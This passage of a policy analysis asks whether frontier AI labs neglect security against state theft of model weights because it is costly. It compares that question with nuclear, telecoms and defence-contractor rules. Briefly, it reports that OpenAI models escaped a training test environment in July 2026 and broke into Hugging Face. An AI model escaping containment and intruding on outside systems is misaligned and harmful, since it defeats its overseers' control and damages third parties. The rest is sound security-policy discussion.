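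Aschenbrenner has an interest in saying that OpenAI punished him for being right. Fortune (2025) reported that he also built a $1.5 billion hedge fund on the forecasts in Situational Awareness, the essay series he published after leaving. The essays warn about what intelligence services can do to AI labs, but the fund's returns depend mainly on how fast AI improves, not on whether anyone steals it. However, he says he turned down OpenAI equity worth nearly $1 million because it required signing a non-disclosure agreement. That suggests he cared about his freedom to criticise the company, though it doesn't confirm any particular criticism.

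Even if everything he says is true, it supports only part of the claim about cost. He told Patel that managers called security their number one priority, but that it lost out whenever it required serious resources or trade-offs. By his account, those managers accepted the threat but did not commit the resources to defend against it, so they had no need to dispute it.

The remark about racism comes closer to disputing the threat, but it suggests a motive other than cost. The Times notes that federal and California law forbid OpenAI to turn people away because of their nationality, so a personnel department would be nervous about a memo on Chinese spies even if security cost nothing. The leaders may also have resented an employee who went over their heads. The board's reported reaction shows that accepting a threat can become expensive even without a legal requirement, because a board that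 has read a warning may order managers to act on it.

### The breach that OpenAI kept quiet

The Times article also revealed a break-in at OpenAI and linked it to the incident Aschenbrenner described. Early in 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed their latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

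OpenAI executives told employees about the break-in at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They thought the hacker was acting privately and knew of no link to another country's government, so they saw no danger to national security. This account comes from two people who spoke anonymously to the New York Times, which was then suing OpenAI over copyright.

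The executives' belief that the hacker was a private individual was convenient, because keeping quiet would have been much harder to justify if they had suspected a foreign government. They also didn't call the FBI, which might have been able to check whether they were right. Even a private hacker can sell stolen design details to a government.

But the executives may have been right that the hacker did not work for a government. Most hackers do not, and the executives may have had evidence about this one that the two sources did not share. Telling the FBI would mainly have embarrassed them. It would not have committed OpenAI to SL4, so the episode is better evidence that a company avoids bad publicity than that it avoids spending on security.

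OpenAI's later behaviour suggests that it was not denying the threat. By mid-2024 it had put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, on its board and on a new safety and security committee. In 2025 it introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and more staff vetting, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). That work reportedly sped up after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI seems to have responded more to a competitor that might take its customers than to warnings about national security, as the economics of theft would predict.

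### Gladstone AI's interviews

The largest collection of insider testimony comes from Gladstone AI, a company that advises US federal agencies. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), the company's founders interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, former intelligence officers and special forces operators. The founders concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab.

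A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws in the company's systems. One could give users access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off the servers undetected. The researcher said that security staff and managers knew about both and left them open for months. Fixing two known flaws costs far less than meeting SL4, so carelessness or a rush to ship products explains the delay better than the cost of stopping a foreign state.

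Former insiders who were interviewed also blamed weak controls on a culture that favours speed. A former cyber operative said that ultra-secure computing "is not a priority" for AI companies. According to the operative, the companies have money, "but not for this", and their talented staff lack the right skills. Harris and Harris themselves thought most lab executives underestimated how effective state espionage could be.

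A footnote records an objection to that last judgement from one former OpenAI researcher. It is the most direct statement of the cost motive that any insider has made. The researcher believes OpenAI's leaders know that China has probably infiltrated the company, but "they don't care". According to the researcher, nobody will fire them for bad security and the government will impose a minor penalty at most, while better security might lose them the race to build human-level AI, along with their power and their "chance at glory".

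The researcher's account supports the idea that labs neglect security because it slows research, but it contradicts the idea that they deny the threat. The leaders it describes privately accept that spies are inside and carry on. As a former colleague, the researcher is better informed than a stranger, but admits to speculating about what the leaders were thinking: "this is just my guess, I don't have direct knowledge".

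The report's wider claims need more caution. Harris and Harris write that during their earlier investigation, which ended in early 2024, insiders said state actors were regularly stealing leading models' weights. They say later events justified these concerns, and cite a Chinese group's phishing emails to OpenAI employees, the Google engineer's theft of trade secrets and a Chinese break-in at Microsoft. These cases show that China is interested and capable, but none of them is a theft of a frontier model's weights.

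Because the interviewees are anonymous and much of the text is redacted, readers can't tell how many people support a claim or whether the same few former OpenAI employees supplied most of the striking quotations. People who left a lab unhappy are also more likely to talk. Harris and Harris wrote the report to work out how a government-backed superintelligence project could succeed, and such a project looks more necessary if private labs leak. Their company also sells advice to the government. But they recommend measures they think are worth taking even without such a project, and they concede that security can slow research so much that it does as much damage as theft.

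Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's technical lead for AI security, described to ChinaTalk in 2026 a "grad student lab" security culture at frontier labs, where people work long weeks to ship products. He had just left Meta to co-found Abundant Security, a security company that benefits when labs worry about their defences.

Some labs have also voluntarily told officials about the threat. Google DeepMind told members of the US House of Representatives in 2023 that it was rethinking how it published research because of how China might use that research, according to The Washington Times (2024). Publishing less has a downside for a lab, since many researchers want credit for their work.

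### The argument that theft cannot be prevented

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an open letter defending the company's decision to give away its model weights. One objection to open weights is that they help China. Zuckerberg's answer was that closing the models would not keep them from China. The argument has five steps:

1. America's adversaries are very good at espionage.
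2. A model fits on a portable drive, so it is fairly easy to steal.
3. Most technology companies are nowhere near working in a way that would make theft harder.
4. If American models were closed, China would therefore get them anyway, while startups, universities and small businesses would not.
5. It is better to publish them.

The first three steps were reasonable in 2024. RAND's interviewees and Dean's estimates both put the leading labs well below the level of security needed to stop states. The fourth step is the weak one because it assumes that security will stay as bad as it is in the third. Even if companies are "far from" making theft harder, they could still improve. The size of the file matters much less when nobody can plug a drive into the machine that holds it. Under RAND's SL5 limit on outgoing data, a two-terabyte model would take more than three years to transfer out.

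Defences that eventually fail can also be worth having, because they make theft slower and more expensive. A leading cyber power can run about 100 operations a year at $10 million each. If better security raised the cost of each one to $100 million, the same budget would pay for only ten. And if a new model stays ahead of freely available ones for six months, a state that takes four months to steal it gets only two months of advantage.

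In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay from August 2026, Zuckerberg writes that innovations spread within months and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He opposes any policy that would slow American releases by even a month. By the same reasoning, security that delays a foreign spy by a month is also valuable.

The fourth step also leaves out thieves other than China. Publishing a model gives it to every government and criminal group, including the many that could not break into a lab. Harris and Harris point out that Russia lacks the chips and talent to train a frontier model but might be able to run a stolen one. A defence that stopped Russia would be useful even if it failed against China.

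The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had reached a similar conclusion, more provocatively, in March 2024. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* (Hetzner, 2024) describes his online argument with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who was defending the company's decision to publish less research. Andreessen replied that if AI really was like the atomic bomb, the government must immediately nationalise OpenAI, because its secrets could so easily reach Beijing. He assumed that China had already penetrated the American labs.

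Andreessen wanted to show that people who justified secrecy by comparing AI to nuclear weapons did not take the comparison seriously themselves. He did not want the government to take over. His point is hard to answer as a criticism of the labs in 2024, but as an argument for openness it leaves out the obvious alternative of keeping the labs private and better protected against theft.

Five months later, Andreessen Horowitz, the firm he co-founded, wrote a letter against SB 1047 that did not mention foreign theft. Doubt about the threat is an unlikely reason for the omission, since he had publicly said that such theft was easy.

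Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and owned its competitor xAI, agreed in the same exchange that it would "certainly be easy for a state actor" to steal OpenAI's secrets. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that aimed to stop only non-state thieves. Musk's remark about OpenAI did not commit xAI to any security spending, whereas a promise to keep state actors out of its own lab would have been expensive.

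Ben Horowitz, the other founder of Andreessen Horowitz, told AWG (2026) in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* that classifying US nuclear research in the 1940s "didn't do anything positive", because Soviet spies still obtained the bomb's design, down to the trigger mechanism. But the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. His conclusion holds only if the Soviets would have taken just as long had the Americans published the design.

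Horowitz also argues that secrecy at Google and OpenAI "was always a delusion" because so many of their staff are Chinese citizens, according to his firm's summary of an interview, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026). This applies more to know-how than to weights, since a lab can stop most of its staff from copying a file but not from remembering an idea. Harris and Harris share his pessimism but draw the opposite conclusion. They assume that China already knows every algorithmic secret the American labs have, and call this "a bad reason to keep leaking" the ones the labs discover next.

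These speakers all stand to gain from openness. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that build on open models. Meta gives models away, and in August 2026 it announced that it would publish the largest American open-weight models (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). Neither has been entirely consistent about the benefits. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence. Holding a model back makes sense only if it keeps the model from at least some dangerous people.

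### Whether secrecy slows defenders more than spies

Defenders of openness have a better argument, which doesn't assume that theft is inevitable. Security restrictions may delay honest users more than they delay a spy, because honest users have to deal with them every day and a spy has to get past them only once.

This argument gained a concrete example in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during training and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Platformer, Hugging Face could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. Nvidia responded by launching an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. When Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether it was worrying that Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model, he avoided the question but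 agreed that it was very important to put such tools "in defenders' hands".

The example is a strong argument against denying defenders access to the best models. It is a weaker argument against guarding the weights, because a lab can secure them and still let a trusted company use the model over the internet. Zuckerberg's essay proposes something similar for the government, which would receive unfinished versions of new models so that it could repair critical systems before the models are released. This would give defenders the models without publishing them, although each extra copy would also need protection.

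At the highest levels of security, the two aims do conflict. Under the draft SL5 Standard, a lab could not serve a model over the internet from its protected network, so a company under attack could not use it. Research would suffer too. Horowitz wonders whether classification hid discoveries that would have helped physics, which he thinks has made startlingly little progress since the 1940s. He offers no evidence of a link and says he doesn't know what the government classified. The loss of talent is easier to show. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds", which came "with some risks".

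This balance depends on the restriction. Limiting how much data can leave a research server slows a thief a great deal but hardly affects an outside defender. A ban on foreign researchers could slow a lab for years, and a spy service might get around it by recruiting an American. Both sides of the argument over "secrecy" in general can therefore find good examples.

### Who denies the threat and who mentions cost

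The table includes people who have spoken about the theft of AI models or know-how, and the interest each might have in the answer.

| Speaker | View of theft by states | Whether cost comes up | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A serious danger that OpenAI neglected | Yes, as a reason managers neglected security | Dismissed employee, later a fund manager |
| Former OpenAI researcher quoted by Gladstone, 2025 | Has probably happened, and leaders know it | Yes, as a guess about leaders' reasons | Unknown |
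| Matt Knight, OpenAI, 2024 | Foreign hiring carries some risk | Yes, in lost talent | Responsible for OpenAI's security |
| Daniela Amodei, Anthropic, 2024 | Would probably not be hugely harmful yet | No | President of a frontier lab |
| Zuckerberg, 2024 | Easy | Only the cost of closed models to others | Open-weight developer |
| Andreessen, 2024 | Has probably happened already | No | Investor in AI startups |
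| Musk, 2024 | Easy | No | Owner of a competitor to OpenAI |
| Horowitz, 2026 | Secrecy cannot prevent it | Only the cost of secrecy to science | Investor in AI startups |
| Unnamed lab security official, 2024 | No concern about theft by China | No | Employee of a frontier lab |

Knight is the only speaker who gives a cost to their own company as a reason for accepting some risk of espionage, and he does so without playing down the risk. The two former employees say other people made decisions based on cost. The investors and Zuckerberg talk about how secrecy harms everyone else. They may be sincere, but this argument is also more appealing than one about their own expenses.

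The same group does sometimes describe China as a threat, but for its influence over open-source AI rather than for theft. In an essay on open-source AI, a16z warns that 80 per cent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and that whoever supplies this technology can influence its direction. More support for American open models would address that danger and help the firm's investments, whereas the guards and locked-down networks needed to prevent theft would not help those investments.

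Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, came closer to playing down theft. In June 2024 she told the Times that it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned the company's latest model, though it might help a bad actor later. She was describing how dangerous the model was, not whether a state wanted it or could take it. In its policy, Anthropic later gave much the same reason for leaving state attackers out of scope.

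Only the security official denies the threat outright. The official reportedly told a colleague that their lab was not concerned about Chinese theft, because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. The story passed from an insider to Edouard Harris of Gladstone and then to The Washington Times, so readers cannot check the wording, the lab or the context. People who privately doubt the threat have little reason to tell a reporter, so the shortage of public denials does not show that doubters are rare inside the labs.

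The official's reason, that there were no strong Chinese models, had nothing to do with cost, but it was a poor one because a state that stole a model for intelligence work would have no reason to publish anything resembling it. DeepSeek's release seven months later, in January 2025, of a model good enough to alarm OpenAI could also have tested this reasoning. If the official sincerely believed it, the release should have made them at least somewhat more worried, whereas an official looking for a reason not to spend money would have needed a new argument.

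## Evidence from nuclear power, telecoms and defence contracting

Like AI labs, American nuclear plant owners, telecoms carriers and defence contractors could save money by arguing about who might attack them, because they faced expensive security rules. Government agencies kept records of their objections, which show that some companies disputed who the attackers might be, but more disputed the remedy or who should pay for it.

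### The attacker a nuclear plant must repel

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, describes the attack that every plant must be able to stop, known as the design basis threat. This description covers the number of attackers, their training, weapons and tactics, and any help they get from an employee. The NRC expects plants to defend against such attackers with "high assurance", and its inspectors stage mock assaults to check.

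The design basis threat is a government threat model that describes the worst attack a nuclear plant's owner must prepare for, though worse attacks are possible. Adding a weapon to the description can oblige every owner to buy a defence against it, so owners have a direct financial interest in how the government describes the terrorist threat.

In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised its definition of the threat that plants must defend against after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In January 2003 the NRC's threat analysts sent a draft to the industry, state governments and other federal agencies. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, objected to several parts. The analysts then sent their final recommendations to the NRC's commissioners,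 who voted on them in April.

| Part of the attack | The trade group's objection | What the analysts did | What the commissioners did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | A bomb that large was unlikely, police would probably detect it, and some sites lacked the land for barriers | Cut it to the size the trade group proposed | Accepted the smaller size |
| Weapons | One would make existing shielding obsolete; another would cost $1–7 million a site at first and up to $2 million a year | Dropped several, kept others | Dropped two more |
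| Violent insider | $2–8 million a site for equipment and $5 million a year for staff | Kept it | Let plants reduce the risk by screening and monitoring staff |

The trade group disputed both the threat and the cost of defending against it. It said terrorists were unlikely to use such a large bomb, and its claim about land was an objection to the defence. At the group's estimate, extra staff to guard against a violent insider would have cost $325 million a year across all 65 sites. The industry said it had spent over $1.2 billion on security improvements since September 2001.

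GAO found that the analysts had made changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. It concluded that the process "created the appearance" that the industry's view of what was feasible had shaped the threat assessment, but it did not establish that this had happened. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable. They had asked for comments while the analysts were still working because they wanted to finish quickly after the 2001 attacks.

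In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that GAO's review described the industry's "inappropriate influence". That is a stronger claim than GAO's own finding, and some of the evidence counts against it. The analysts kept the violent insider in the threat description, although it had the largest annual cost in the trade group's comments. They also had a plausible reason for reducing the size of the bomb, since terrorists had rarely used one as large as the draft described.

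The commissioners' decision to drop two more weapons is harder to explain. The analysts had strong evidence for both. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The joint decision gave no reason for dropping them. One commissioner wrote that the weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States, and another wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. A commissioner who wanted to keep them told GAO that the defence against one was affordable.

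The Department of Energy is a useful comparison because it sets a design basis threat for its own sites. GAO found that the department and the NRC had used similar intelligence on the size of terrorist groups and vehicle bombs. But the department's threat included weapons that the NRC's did not, and defending against them would have required substantial extra security at commercial plants. We would expect this difference if cost were a motive, since the government was paying for security at its own sites. But the law also restricts the weapons private guards can carry, which gave the NRC a non-financial reason to expect less of them.

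In *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that made most of these requirements permanent, the NRC denied that cost had determined the threat and noted that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate. Because regulators cannot reject a defence for being too expensive, this restriction may unintentionally give a company that does not want to pay more reason to argue that the attack is unlikely or that the government should stop it.

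GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments, so that threat analysts would not hear about costs while they judged the intelligence. GAO later marked this recommendation as implemented. It also wanted explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop, but the NRC argued that detailed criteria would restrict its judgement too much. An AI lab could easily adopt the first reform by having one team assess the threat from foreign spies and another estimate the cost of stopping them.

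### Enemies of the United States

Since 1967, companies applying for a reactor licence have not had to provide special protection against attacks by foreign governments or other enemies of the United States. This exemption is in 10 CFR 50.13, the NRC regulation titled *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*.

The D.C. Circuit's *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968) explains the origin of the rule against considering enemy attacks in reactor licensing. A Florida utility wanted to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who lived in Miami, feared that Cuba might bomb them during the decades they would operate. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, refused to consider that possibility when it licensed the reactors, and turned its existing practice into a formal rule.

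The commission argued that nobody could accurately predict an enemy attack and that a civilian reactor could not withstand every modern weapon. It added that Americans traditionally relied on the military for such protection and shared the cost as citizens, and that much of the relevant information was secret. The court upheld the rule because Congress had not told the commission to consider enemy attacks. It understood the commission to have decided that making applicants prove they could withstand an attack would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

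In this case, the government exempted the utility from defending against hostile states, and did so without finding that Cuba was harmless. The utility therefore had a smaller security duty and did not have to dispute the threat. Cost was part of the reasoning, but the commission and the court discussed it openly.

AI companies make a similar argument when they say they cannot stop the most capable states without government help. The argument is strongest for attacks that only a government can stop, such as a bomber headed for a reactor. But a spy who steals model weights may come in through the lab's own staff or software. Intelligence agencies can warn the lab and help vet its employees, but the lab still has to control who can copy the weights. Leaving the defence to government also works only if an agency agrees to provide it.

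The nuclear industry later tried to extend the exemption. In 2003 its trade group argued that the larger bomb and some of the disputed weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States. In comments on the 2007 rule, industry representatives argued that any tougher design basis threat would conflict with the exemption. The NRC disagreed because the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, not who sponsors them. RAND's operational capacities are also defined by what attackers can do, so a rule for AI labs could require them to block OC4 operations and leave OC5 to a joint effort with government.

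The NRC is now reconsidering how much security plants need. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal from June, would loosen many rules and save the industry an estimated $557 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. The NRC (2026) promised in its announcement to focus on "credible risks" and remove unnecessary burdens, both of which a presidential order had told it to do.

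In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, its nuclear safety director, Edwin Lyman, says the proposal's "clear objective" is to let owners cut security spending. The group warns that owners could replace their armed response forces with local police. However, some of the estimated savings come from changes to drug testing and paperwork, and the proposal would strengthen protection against theft of some nuclear fuels. The proposal was probably not yet final in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

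### Salt Typhoon and the telecoms carriers

Whereas the nuclear industry was arguing about attacks that had not happened at an American plant, telecoms carriers faced a security rule after a foreign state had already broken into their networks. In September 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had infiltrated American carriers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, counts at least eight affected companies, in a spying campaign that reached dozens of countries. According to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the hackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses rather than zero-days.

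The FCC responded on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. It ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required carriers to protect their networks from unlawful interception. It said carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords, limiting access by employees' roles and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Failing to fix known flaws would also appear to breach the duty. The FCC proposed further rules that would have made a much wider group of companies, including broadcasters, write and follow plans for managing security risks.

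Three trade associations, CTIA, NCTA and USTelecom, asked the FCC in February to withdraw the ruling. They did not deny that China had attacked the carriers. In a letter that October, they described Salt Typhoon as a state-backed group with "unlimited resources against which private sector companies alone cannot defend themselves". They also listed voluntary improvements, including faster fixes for known flaws and tighter access controls, and argued that cooperation with federal agencies was working.

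The letter combined two of the positions a company can take to avoid the cost of security: that it cannot defend itself, and that the government must help. The first is weak here because Salt Typhoon had exploited avoidable security gaps. Fixing them might not have kept the group out for good, but it would have forced it to find a harder way in.

The FCC withdrew both the ruling and the proposed rules on 20 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *FCC Rescinds Biden-Era Cyber Rule Meant to Address Salt Typhoon* (2025) reports that the vote followed party lines. The majority concluded that the ruling had misread the wiretapping law, which covers interceptions inside a carrier's "switching premises", not its whole network. The majority also thought the FCC could not enforce the law without first adopting detailed rules, and called the standard vague and potentially costly, especially since it applied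 to every carrier regardless of size or risk.

Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing that voluntary promises "without teeth" would not stop state-sponsored hackers and that the break-ins had shown companies had little incentive to fix their weaknesses. She had proposed writing clearer rules with public comment, which would have answered several of the majority's objections, but her colleagues declined. The associations petitioned against the January ruling, so their petition doesn't show whether they would have accepted a clearer one.

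In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), three associations welcomed the decision and called the old rules "prescriptive and counterproductive". They objected to the remedy but did not dispute who the attacker was. The episode is good evidence that companies will resist a security mandate even when nobody doubts that a state has attacked them. A confirmed theft of model weights might therefore do little to make AI labs welcome a binding rule.

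The telecoms case is weaker evidence that cost was the carriers' motive. The FCC's order contains no estimate of compliance costs, and the legal objections were substantial. Some carriers were already doing much of what the ruling described, so withdrawing it would not have saved them the cost of those measures. They may have cared more about avoiding penalties and lawsuits after the next break-in, or about being free to change their defences without asking a regulator. That freedom would also have appealed to a company that wanted to cut its spending later.

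### The Pentagon's certification for contractors

Defence contractors have long known that foreign states want their designs. In 2016 a Chinese businessman pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on American military aircraft. Since the end of 2017 the Pentagon has required contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to follow 110 security requirements. Contractors mostly vouched for their own compliance, and in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that they were not following the requirements consistently.

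The Pentagon uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors meet its cybersecurity requirements. The first version, in 2020, had five levels and required outside assessors at every level. Small companies complained about the expense, and in 2021 the Pentagon cut the levels to three and let many contractors assess themselves. The table gives rounded cost estimates from the rule the Pentagon completed in October 2024.

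| Level | Who checks the company | Cost to a small company | Cost to a larger company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: basic contract information | The company, every year | $6,000 a year | $4,000 a year |
| 2: some sensitive information | The company, every three years | $37,000 per three years | $49,000 per three years |
| 2: most sensitive information | An outside assessor, every three years | $105,000 per three years | $118,000 per three years |
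| 3: information that needs protection from advanced persistent threats | The government, every three years | $2.7 million at first, then $490,000 a year, plus assessment | $21.1 million at first, then $4.1 million a year, plus assessment |

Outside certification at Level 2 costs small and large companies about the same amount, so it takes a far larger share of a small company's revenue. A company with $2 million in annual revenue would spend about 1.75 per cent of it on certification, while one with $2 billion would spend about 0.002 per cent. Small companies told the Pentagon that the expense could drive them out of defence work, and asked for financial help and more time.

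The figures for Levels 1 and 2 cover only the cost of checking security measures. The Pentagon left out the cost of the measures themselves because contractors already had to have them. A small company that had never installed them would therefore face a much larger bill than the one in the table. But if it objected to that bill, it would be objecting to work it had already agreed to do in its contracts.

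Most of these objections were about the remedy and who should pay for it. Some contractors also complained that officials marked too much information as sensitive, which comes closer to saying that spies would not want it. They could make that complaint while accepting that China steals weapons designs, since a machine shop that makes one bracket for an aircraft may well have little worth stealing.

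The Pentagon kept the programme but introduced it slowly. It extended the first phase from six months to a year after companies commented on the draft. Self-assessments began to appear in new contracts on 10 November 2025. Under the schedule, outside certification would begin a year later and Level 3 a year after that, with full coverage in November 2028.

The Pentagon also expected only about 1,500 of some 221,000 contractors, or less than 1 per cent, to need Level 3, its strongest set of protections. Although it took foreign espionage very seriously, it did not think every supplier should pay to defend against it. A similar limit for AI would put the heaviest duties on the few labs whose models a state would most want to steal.

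### How far the comparison with AI goes

Defence contractors can often recover security costs through the prices they charge the government. Regulators let some utilities that own nuclear plants pass approved costs on to electricity customers, though other plants sell power in competitive markets. A frontier lab that raises its prices to pay for SL4 may lose customers to a lab that keeps its prices lower. If companies in the older industries resisted security costs they could partly pass on, a lab that cannot pass them on has a stronger reason to resist.

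Lost time also matters more in AI. Extra guards at a nuclear plant do not reduce its electricity output, and a contractor that encrypts its drawings can still build the part. The cost estimates from these industries therefore leave out slower research, which may be the largest burden that security places on an AI lab.

The three industries also differ in their history of attacks. Carriers and contractors knew that foreign states had already stolen their information. Nuclear regulators had to estimate the threat from terrorist attacks on other targets, mostly abroad, and GAO found no current intelligence of a specific plan to attack an American plant. Nuclear power had the weakest evidence of the three, and its companies disputed the assumed attacker most directly. AI's history of attacks is closer to that of nuclear power, because no state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier lab's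 weights.

But the rules differed in another way that could explain this just as well. The NRC's description of the attacker determined what plants had to buy, so disputing that description could save them money. The FCC and the Pentagon mostly listed security measures, which companies would have had to take regardless of what they said about China. If the wording of the rule made the difference, AI companies should be most tempted to dispute the threat under rules like the EU Code, where a company must defend against states only if it expects them to attack. They would have less reason to do so under a rule that limited how many people could copy the weights.
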